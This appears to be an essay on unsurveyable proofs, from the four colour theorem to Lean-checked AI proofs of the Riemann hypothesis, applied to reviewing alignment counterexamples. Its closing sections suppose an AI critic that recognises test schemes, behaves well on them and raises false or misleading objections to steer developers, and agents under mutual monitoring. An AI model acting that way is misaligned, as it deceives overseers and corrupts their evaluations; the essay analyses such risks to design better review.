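A counterexample may be so long that no reviewer can read it and no second AI system can find its flaw. Mathematicians have dealt with arguments that long for half a century. Until 1976, they took for granted that a proof would be surveyable, meaning that a competent person could read and follow all of it. That year, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four color theorem using more than a thousand hours of computer time.

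### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Each country has to be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a corner may share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a readable proof in 1879, but it contained a mistake that Percy Heawood found only eleven years later.

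Appel and Haken kept Kempe's strategy. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with the fewest countries. Four colours are then enough for any smaller map. They aimed to show that this smallest counterexample can't exist.

Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, limits what such a map can look like. If three borders meet at every corner, then 3V = 2E, so 6F − 2E = 12. If the surrounding sea counts as a country and each country is labelled with 6 minus its number of neighbours, the labels add up to 12. At least one label must be positive, so some country has five neighbours or fewer.

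Kempe tried to show that a smallest counterexample can't contain such a country. His argument works for a country with four neighbours. He removes the country and colours the rest of the map with four colours. If the neighbours use only three of them, the fourth is free for the missing country. Otherwise the neighbours are, in order around it, red, blue, green and yellow. He then follows the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red. If it does, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue.

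For a country with five neighbours Kempe needed two swaps, and Heawood drew a map in which one swap spoils the other.

Appel and Haken therefore looked at larger clusters of countries, called configurations. They needed an unavoidable list, meaning that every smallest counterexample must contain at least one configuration on it. They also needed each configuration to be reducible, meaning that no smallest counterexample could contain it, because one could always turn a four-colouring of some smaller map into a four-colouring of the whole. If every configuration on an unavoidable list is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample, and so no counterexample at all.

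To show that their list was unavoidable, they treated the numbers that add up to 12 as electric charge and moved the charge between countries according to hundreds of rules. The total stays at 12, so some country must end up with positive charge. They worked out by hand what could surround that country. The list had 1,834 configurations, which they later cut to fewer than 1,500.

The computer checked that each configuration was reducible by going through the possible colourings of the ring of countries around it. The largest rings had 14 countries and 199,291 colourings each, even if colourings that differ only in the names of the colours are counted once.

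### What the later proofs made certain

The handwork in Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem was at least as hard to trust as the computer work, which people remember as the controversial part. It filled more than 400 pages of microfiche, which Haken's daughter Dorothea helped to check. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, a student in Aachen, checked about 40% of the argument that the list of configurations was unavoidable and found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired.

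Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to verify the original proof but soon gave up. They decided it would be more useful to find their own, which they published in 1997. It follows the same plan with 633 configurations and only 32 rules for moving charge. A computer could check both halves in a few hours, and anyone could download the programs and run them.

That removed the need to trust hundreds of pages of hand-checked cases, but readers still had to trust that the programs did what the paper required. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, addressed this by writing the whole proof in the proof assistant Coq. He defined the reducibility test as a program in Coq, proved that every configuration the program reports as reducible really is, and had Coq run it on all 633 configurations.

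| Proof | Configurations | Who or what checked that the list was unavoidable | What a sceptic still had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken, 1976 | 1,834 | People | The programs and the case-by-case handwork |
| Robertson and colleagues, 1997 | 633 | A program | The programs and their fit with the paper |
| Gonthier, 2005 | 633 | Coq | Coq's kernel, the computer, and the formal statement of the theorem |

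The last entry is much smaller than the others. A person can read the formal statement in an afternoon. Mathematicians use the same kernel for many other proofs, so someone is more likely to find a bug in it than in a program written for one theorem.

### Is such a proof an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-color theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He didn't doubt that the theorem was true, but no person had checked, or could check, the whole reducibility part of its proof. Mathematicians believed that part because it was computed by a machine they had reasons to think reliable. Those reasons come from physics, engineering and experience with computers, so Tymoczko concluded that part of the proof is a kind of experiment and that the theorem is not known by reasoning alone.

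Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians and a genius among them, Simon. Simon first proves many results that the others can follow. Then he starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, saying only that he has checked them himself. The Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting a computer than the Martians have for trusting Simon.

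Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. In Teller's view, a sequence of valid steps is a proof whether or not anyone can survey it. Surveying is one way to check the steps, and Appel and Haken had used another. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in the same year that the experiment, if it is one, was nothing new. Ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and a mathematician who trusts a long calculation relies on memory, legible handwriting and having been careful in the past.

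Kempe's flawed proof supports Detlefsen and Luker, since it was fully surveyable and people still believed it for eleven years. Teller's distinction also seems right, but it doesn't remove Tymoczko's problem. Whatever a proof is, someone who relies on an unsurveyable one needs reasons to think it is valid, and those reasons are partly about machines. Gonthier reduced the amount of machinery people have to trust, but they still have to trust some.

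The story about Simon leaves out the most important difference between him and a computer program. The Martians can't rerun Simon, but a sceptic can rerun a program on another computer or write a different program to do the same job.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

In 1998 Thomas Hales, with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of Johannes Kepler's 1611 conjecture that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the usual grocer's pile of oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

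*Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years the panel's head, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. An editor wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy and would never be able to certify the proof. The journal published it in 2005.

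The remaining 1% of doubt wasn't about any particular step, so Hales had no specific objection to answer. He had already started a project called Flyspeck to write the entire proof in formal language, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. He and 21 colleagues finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) cites the project as a case where people could understand a proof but still needed a machine to confirm that it was valid.

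Formal proofs were rare until recently because they took so much work. A team had to want certainty enough to spend years on a result that most experts already believed. AI systems now make formal proofs so easy to produce that one can exist before anybody understands the argument or has even written it down in ordinary language.

### A counterexample that people made readable

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane.

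A large square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart has fairly many pairs of points at distance 1, because each point inside it has four such neighbours. Most points also have 8 others at distance √5 and 16 at distance √65, so shrinking the grid until one of these distances becomes the unit raises the count. Erdős showed that the best choice of distance for each number of points n makes the count grow slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Precisely, for every ε > 0, the count should be at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

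No single arrangement of points can refute this claim, because it is only about large enough n. A counterexample needs a method for producing larger and larger arrangements, and a proof that their counts stay above n^(1+δ) for some fixed positive δ. A reviewer can check Lander and Parkin's counterexample by multiplying out the fifth powers, but measuring distances isn't enough here, so the reviewer has to follow the proof.

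Nine mathematicians verified the model's argument, shortened it and explained it in their own paper. Anyone with the right training can now work through the counterexample without relying on OpenAI or the nine mathematicians. Shortening the proof also made it easier to check, because a shorter argument has fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes another AI proof that, unlike other recent ones, experts had worked through by October. The theorem is that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie at least a fixed distance from a certain line. A proof of the full hypothesis, which is much stronger, followed a month later, and nobody had worked through it.

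### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The points where the zeta function equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof he had found with Claude.

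Alpöge released the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis only as Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files, about 17 million lines with no comments, and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and was unfit to publish. He later called that figure a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Reading that many at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take 625 days.

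The people who maintain Lean and its library Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes through the four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's release:

1. The statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it.
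2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it, and all got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Comparator and a second, independent tool both matched the theorem in Alpöge's code to the statement in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted the exported file, including Lean's own kernel and checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

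The first answer is unusually strong for an AI-written proof, because the statement existed long before the proof did. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement was added to Mathlib. The statement fits on two lines: for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, while Lean requires every function to have an ordinary value at every point. So a reader has very little to check before knowing what the 17 million lines prove, although Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is longer.

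Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks as they finished. The copies of Mathlib's files that the proof used matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a hidden change to a definition. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. The independent checker nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it after a little over three minutes.

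It was worth running several checkers because Lean's kernel and nanoda had both accepted July's bogus Collatz disproof. Unlike the others, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The checkers ran on the exported file instead of on Alpöge's code, so any malicious commands in the code couldn't have interfered with them.

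The Lean and Mathlib communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers of the exported file on 21 November, but according to Maier that run had not finished on the morning of the 22nd. By then, Lean's kernel had accepted all 175,187 files in a separate check, one at a time. No checker rejected the proof, though some older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined to process it because they didn't support one kind of definition in it.

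Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, so one company's AI helped both write and test the proof. That would be a serious weakness if the testing had required judgement. But other people repeated the runs on their own machines, and con-leche needs only about 50 gigabytes of memory.

The code also proves less than some headlines suggested. It covers the original hypothesis and a generalised version for one family of related functions, Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about broader families.

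### How digested a proof is

On the day of the announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new results by how "digested" they were. All three relied heavily on AI. The first two show that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time without an outside force acting on the fluid.

| Result | What people could read |
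|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Euler equations, for fluids without friction | A human-readable proof |
| Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations, for fluids with friction | A technically readable paper with a clear strategy, which still needs proper writing up |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis | Nothing but Lean code |

All three come with Lean code, so their order doesn't reflect how likely they are to be true. In the Navier–Stokes paper, readers can follow the plan even where the details are rough. The computer builds an approximate solution that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

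A proof can also be readable and wrong. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and a leading number theorist had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Vakil added a warning about eight hours later, after several readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

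Efforts to understand Alpöge's proof began almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes three main stages. The first shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay within an upper limit throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would eventually push the sums over that limit. The third rules out non-trivial zeros with real part less than 1/2, because the function's symmetry would give each one a mirror image with real part greater than 1/2, which the second stage has already excluded.

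Lean confirmed the last two stages separately, assuming the upper limit. People can therefore survey the outline of the proof and some of its parts, but only machines have gone through the first stage, which contains nearly all the difficulty. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

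### Certainty without understanding

For many purposes, mathematicians only need to know that the hypothesis is true. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that they have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These results now hold unconditionally, and mathematicians can use them without understanding Alpöge's argument.

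One such result is Robin's inequality, which states that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where γ ≈ 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. A single number with a divisor sum exceeding this limit would have disproved the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone could have confirmed it quickly. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's code with an existing formal proof to show that no such number exists, and Comparator has checked the combination from end to end.

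The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede think that calling this a solution misses what mathematicians wanted. They distinguish a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous valid argument without understanding its main ideas. AI systems can now produce proofs that are valid in the logical sense but not intelligible.

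De Toffoli and Duede hold that a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible, so they treat insight without a complete proof as just as serious a failure as a correct proof that nobody understands. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that William Thurston had announced a major theorem in geometry with great insight but without complete proofs, which left other mathematicians unable to build on it.

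In a later essay, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede also argue that a proof is special because you can in principle check all of it yourself, without having to trust anyone else. A person who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it seems to be trusting a machine, much as Tymoczko's Martians trusted Simon.

This argument is weaker than the one about ideas. Anyone with a large enough computer can check Alpöge's proof in minutes without trusting him, Anthropic or the Lean community's report, although they have to trust a checker and the machine it runs on. Hardly anyone could check a 1,000-page proof on paper for themselves. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians have to trust one another about fields outside their own, and that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes.

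Their argument about ideas is harder to answer, and people who fully accept the Lean check often agree with it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard, whose questions the Lean and Mathlib communities used, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but he also thought that extracting its ideas would take years. So the two sides disagree less about whether the hypothesis is true than about whether a result must also be explained before it is called "proved".

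An unreadable solution might even do harm. Two months earlier, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated answer to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Much of the problem's value lay in what people would learn by solving it. Engineers already simulate fluids well enough for practical purposes, and a theorem about whether the equations can break down would change little in weather forecasting.

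Others want to change what mathematicians get credit for. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) argues that proofs were a stand-in for human understanding, and that they become less valuable as one once they can appear without it. He proposes rewarding "motivated explanations" the way the profession has rewarded new proofs. Tao has similarly called for less emphasis on being first to prove a theorem and more on digesting the proof, until the theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett).

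Alpöge expects his argument to become far shorter, which is plausible because he was in a hurry and believes that much of it is unnecessary. But the four-colour theorem shows that a proof can become far more certain without becoming much easier to understand. The 1997 proof cut the list of configurations by more than half, and Gonthier's made an error extremely unlikely. Both still depend on a computer checking 633 cases, and neither gives a short reason why four colours are enough.

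## Alignment counterexamples too complex to follow

A reviewer can sometimes accept an alignment counterexample that nobody has read, for the same reason that mathematicians accept the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. Whether the reviewer can do so depends on which part of the counterexample is long.

Suppose the proposers of a scheme have written in Lean the claim that an agent trained their way keeps its off switch working in every environment that meets certain conditions. An AI critic sends a Lean proof that the claim is false. The proof can be any length, because Lean checks it and the reviewer only has to understand the claim.

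The claim is usually much shorter than its proof. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean code for ten proofs that OpenAI had released. The proofs filled about 21.6 million bytes and the statements about 57,000, or 0.26% of the total. One disputed statement ran to 223 lines, which the paper calls "an afternoon's work for the right reader". According to OpenAI's records, a machine had reviewed the statements, but no human expert in the field had.

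An alignment claim would be longer, because the reviewer would also have to read new definitions of "agent" and "off switch".

### Where the comparison with proofs breaks down

The comparison is weaker when people haven't agreed on a formal definition of a bad outcome, the way they agree on what it means for a zero of the zeta function to lie on the critical line. Suppose a critic proves that, in a model of the economy, a scheme leads to AI-run firms holding 90% of all farmland within ten years. Lean can check the proof, but if the proposers reply that people own the firms and are content, Lean can't settle whether the outcome is bad.

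A counterexample can be too large for anyone to picture, but size alone doesn't make it hard to follow. The function li(x) estimates how many primes there are below x. According to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact check published online, the estimate has never fallen below the true count in any case checked up to 10¹⁹, but mathematicians have proved that it does near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶. Nobody could list the primes up to that point, but it is easy to understand that the true count overtakes the estimate there.

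A counterexample involving a simulated society of two million AI agents may have no short description. A program can check any assumption that the proposers wrote down precisely, such as that no agent can reach its own switch. But if they also meant the scheme only for societies roughly like ours, a person has to understand the simulated society as a whole to judge whether it qualifies.

The comparison is weakest when the argument uses concepts people lack, as Bowkis and colleagues fear some AI-written alignment research will. A strange concept in the middle of a Lean proof doesn't prevent checking, because its definition reduces to terms Lean already has and the final statement needn't mention it. In a prose argument, the critic might claim that capable systems develop a property K and that systems with K turn against their owners. A reviewer who can't grasp K can't check either claim.

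The reviewer could still test whether K is useful by having the critic use it to predict which of 100 newly trained models will cheat on a task. If 95 predictions are right, when guessing would get about 50, K probably tracks something real. That would be evidence about models like those 100, but much weaker evidence about the far more capable systems in the critic's argument.

### A failure without an explanation

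A confirmed counterexample that nobody can follow shows the proposers that their scheme fails, but not why. They can learn something about the cause by changing one part of the scheme, asking the critic to attack it again, and checking whether the failure survives. But they may find a change that blocks this one case and leaves the cause in place. They would then have excluded the counterexample, as Delta did with the picture frame, without learning why the scheme fails.

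As an idea for future work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to condense AI research that could also be used to test explanations. An AI system would reduce a large body of research to a few new results, and would be scored on how well a second system could predict the original conclusions from those results alone. For a counterexample, the second system could read the critic's one-page explanation and predict which of 50 altered versions of the scheme still fail. If the explanation doesn't improve the predictions, it is probably worthless. Since an explanation might help an AI system but not a person, the proposers should try the same test themselves.

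### Asking for a certificate

A reviewer who can't follow the critic's work can ask for a certificate, data that lets a simple program confirm the answer so that the reviewer doesn't have to trust the answer's source. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that only programs that supply certificates are satisfactory for complex tasks. Two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, came to this view after their own software library had a bug in its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines.

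One of their examples also works with AI agents. Suppose a scheme divides agents into two teams that monitor each other. Its proposers claim they can always divide the agents so that no two that exchange messages are on the same team. A critic replies that a particular network of 10,000 agents can't be divided this way.

The certificate is a ring of five agents, each exchanging messages with the next. If the first is on team A, the second must be on B, the third on A, the fourth on B and the fifth on A. But the fifth also exchanges messages with the first, which is on A too. The reviewer checks five links and can ignore the other 9,995 agents.

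The reviewer needs to understand why a ring with an odd number of agents proves the critic right. McConnell and colleagues consider this understanding as important as the simplicity of the checking program. The reviewer doesn't need to know how the critic found the ring, or that every network that can't be divided contains such a ring.

Certificates can be strong or weak. A weak certificate proves that either the input broke the rules or the answer is correct, without showing which. That isn't enough for a counterexample, because a case that breaks the scheme's assumptions doesn't refute the scheme. The reviewer also needs proof that the assumptions hold.

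Some permanent failures have certificates too. Suppose a simulated agent and its surroundings can be in a million states. The critic sends a list of 40,000 states, one of which the agent is known to reach. A short program checks that the off switch doesn't work in any state on the list and that every possible next step from those states leads to a state on the list. If both checks pass, the switch will never work again once the agent reaches a listed state.

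McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 algorithms that produce certificates. They also prove that any deterministic program with a formal proof of correctness can produce weak certificates with little loss of speed. They call that construction artificial, and finding a natural certificate for a new problem takes ingenuity. A failure story has no certificate, because no simple program can check whether engineers would have believed a false report.

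### Asking for a smaller case

The reviewer can also ask the critic to remove every part of the case that isn't needed to produce the failure. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) automated this for software bugs with delta debugging, which tries removing large parts of a failing input, then smaller ones, and keeps any removal that leaves the failure in place. Printing one 896-line web page crashed the Mozilla browser, and delta debugging reduced the page to a single eight-character tag.

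The simulated factory in the debate example, where staff press the shutdown button whenever the overheating alarm sounds, might have eight features:

1. The agent can change the temperature that sets off the alarm.
2. The factory runs a night shift.
3. Deliveries sometimes arrive late.
4. A second production line makes spare parts.
5. The machines need weekly maintenance.
6. New staff join every month.
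7. Staff press the button when the alarm sounds.
8. Output is higher on some days than on others.

The failure is that the agent arranges its own shutdown on bad days. This failure needs features 1, 7 and 8, but the reviewer doesn't know that yet. The steps below follow an example by Zeller and Hildebrandt.

| Features kept | Does the failure occur? | What the method does next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, then 5–8 | No | Tries smaller groups |
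| 1–2, then 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | No | Tries removing one pair at a time |
| 3–8 | No | Puts 1 and 2 back |
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | Yes | Discards 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Discards 5 and 6 |
| 1, 2, 7 and 8, each alone | No | Tries removing one feature at a time |
| 2, 7, 8 | No | Puts 1 back |
| 1, 7, 8 | Yes | Discards 2 |
| 1 and 8, then 1 and 7 | No | Stops with 1, 7 and 8 |

This takes fewer than 20 runs, whereas trying every combination would take 256. The three remaining features explain the failure: the agent can trigger the alarm, the alarm makes staff press the button, and some days are worth avoiding. With only these features left, the reviewer can do the arithmetic by hand.

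The method guarantees only that removing any single remaining feature would stop the failure. A smaller case may still exist. For example, if the factory also had a heater and a cooler that cancelled each other out, removing either one might disrupt the alarm and stop the failure, but the failure would still occur if both were removed.

A shrunken case may also fail for a different reason than the original. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to six Unix programs, which crashed in 42 of 96 runs, and then shrank the inputs. When they shrank them again, this time requiring each input to crash the program at the same point as the original, the results for three programs were longer. Some of the shorter inputs had presumably triggered other bugs. In the factory, removing all the staff would leave nobody to press the button, which is a different failure from the one the critic reported.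 Each test of a shrunken case should therefore check that the original failure still occurs and that the scheme's assumptions still hold.

Some failures need a large case. One of the six programs crashed only on inputs with at least 2,121 characters in a row without a line break, though such an input is easy to describe as a very long line. A failure that needs a million interacting agents might have an equally simple description, but delta debugging wouldn't produce it.

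### Asking for lemmas

When the argument is long, the reviewer can ask the critic to divide it into lemmas, which are intermediate results with short statements. Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, used a shared plan of this kind to coordinate AI agents. Under human supervision, the agents wrote a 126,367-line Lean proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory in 63 days. The theorem was true, but the work corrected mistakes in several conditions and error bounds in the published proof, which a reviewer who checked only the final statement would have missed.

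Lemmas also help when Lean can check only part of an argument. The critic can state the uncertain part as an explicit assumption, as readers of the Riemann proof did with its hardest estimate in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. For an alignment scheme, Lean might confirm that the scheme fails if lemma 6 is true, namely that staff will trust an alarm that has been wrong nine times in ten. People can then test lemma 6 with an experiment on how staff respond to alarms, without having to argue about the rest of the derivation.

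Splitting an argument into lemmas offers less protection if no part of it is formal. A critic can split a false argument into lemmas that all look plausible, and neither side may be able to find the false lemma, as with obfuscated arguments in debates.

AI critics may not choose good lemmas unless asked to. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with expanded versions that repeat a lemma's full argument wherever the proof uses it. Using lemmas shortened AI-written proofs by 31% of the maximum possible, compared with 73% for proofs in Lean's human-written library. Among proofs that didn't call automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%.

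A long counterexample isn't necessarily complicated. According to Landymore, Alpöge said he had deliberately let the Riemann proof grow because he couldn't make it readable anyway. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) describes the opposite approach. The researchers had an advantage because they had already verified and understood a long proof of their main theorem. They condensed it into an outline and used language models to explore other arguments. One of these led to a much shorter proof, which they checked and wrote up themselves.

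### Why reading a sample isn't enough

A reviewer with little time might read a few steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 has only a 5% chance of finding the mistake, even if they never overlook a mistake in a step they read. To have a 95% chance, they would have to read 950 steps. If ten steps were wrong, a reviewer who read 50 would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

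Checking a sample of steps can show whether an argument is generally careless, but it can miss a single false step, which is enough to make a counterexample invalid. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (Sudan, 2009) notes that the familiar "proofs" that 1 = 2 hide one subtle error among correct steps.

Computer scientists can rewrite proofs so that they can be checked by sampling. Arora's *How NP Got a New Definition* describes a reader who examines only 300 randomly chosen bits of a rewritten proof several thousand pages long. A correct proof always passes, while any supposed proof of a false claim has only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of passing.

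The rewriting spreads every mistake across the whole text, much like the error-correcting codes that protect data against damage. A very simple code turns the numbers 3 and 5 into the line y = 3 + 5x and lists the value of y for each whole number x from 0 to 999. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives the line y = 3 + 6x, which changes all 999 entries after the first.

The reader doesn't know which line to expect, so they compare entries with each other. On a straight line, the entry halfway between two others is always their average. If someone tampers with many entries to hide a change, the list stops being a line, and random comparisons soon reveal it. Real versions use more complicated curves and include comparisons that test whether the encoded proof follows the rules of logic. A false claim then fails a fixed share of the possible comparisons, however long the proof is.

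The rewriting is mechanical, so it has to start from a formal proof. A program can't encode the rule that each sentence must follow from the ones before it unless somebody has defined "follow" exactly. This makes the method useless for a failure story. Anyone who has a formal proof can usually have Lean check all of it, so the method would help most with proofs too large for the reviewer's computer.

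### When the case stays undecided

Sometimes the critic can't supply a certificate, a smaller case or useful lemmas, and nobody can say whether the counterexample is valid. Developers still have to decide whether to use the scheme.

Let p be the probability that the flaw is real, L the loss from ignoring a real flaw, and c the loss from holding the scheme back. The expected loss from going ahead is pL, so the developers should hold the scheme back when pL is greater than c. If L is 1,000 and c is 10, they should hold it back when p is above 1%.

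Investigating first may reduce the average loss. At p = 2%, the average loss is 20 for going ahead and 10 for holding back. Suppose an investigation adds a loss of 2 and always shows whether the flaw is real. The developers then hold the scheme back only if the flaw is real, and the average loss is 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.2. Even if the investigation fails half the time and they hold the scheme back whenever it does, the average loss is only 7.1.

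Holding a scheme back can be risky, because developers may use another scheme in the meantime. If that scheme has a probability q of an equally harmful flaw, the expected loss from holding back is c + qL. Developers should then hold the first scheme back only when p is greater than q + c/L. With q = 3%, the threshold rises from 1% to 4%.

One objection is that an AI critic could block any scheme it wanted to, because an unreadable counterexample takes almost no effort to write and a 1% threshold is low.

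One reply is that an objection should change p only as much as the critic's record justifies. Suppose developers think there is a 0.5% chance that a scheme has a fatal flaw. If the critic objects to 90% of flawed schemes and 30% of sound ones, its objection raises p to

(0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.995) ≈ 1.5%

which is enough to hold the scheme back. If it also objects to 90% of sound schemes, p stays at 0.5% and the developers go ahead. A critic that objects to everything therefore loses its power to block anything.

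To learn these rates, developers need schemes that they already know to be sound or flawed. They could write small formal schemes and prove whether each one is sound. But a critic that recognised the tests could behave well on them and raise false objections only to the schemes that mattered, so a good record on small schemes offers limited protection.

Developers can also ask the critic to examine alternative schemes. If the same objection applies to the scheme they would otherwise use, p and q rise together and the comparison between the two schemes hardly changes. This makes it harder to steer developers with a vague objection, though a critic could still lie about which schemes the objection applies to.

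Developers could also delay the scheme only briefly when they can't follow an objection. During the delay, the critic would have to produce something people can check. One delay with a loss of 0.5 is easy to justify, but twenty would do as much harm as holding the scheme back, so the developers would have to limit how many a critic can cause. When the time runs out, they would go back to judging by the critic's record. They would therefore sometimes ignore a real flaw that the critic couldn't explain in time.

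None of these replies helps much when the possible loss is enormous. If L is ten million and c is still 10, the threshold is one in a million, and nobody can show that an untested scheme is that safe. Under the rule, developers should then hold the scheme back even if no critic has objected. To justify going ahead, they have to argue that the loss would be smaller, waiting would do more harm, or the alternatives are at least as dangerous.
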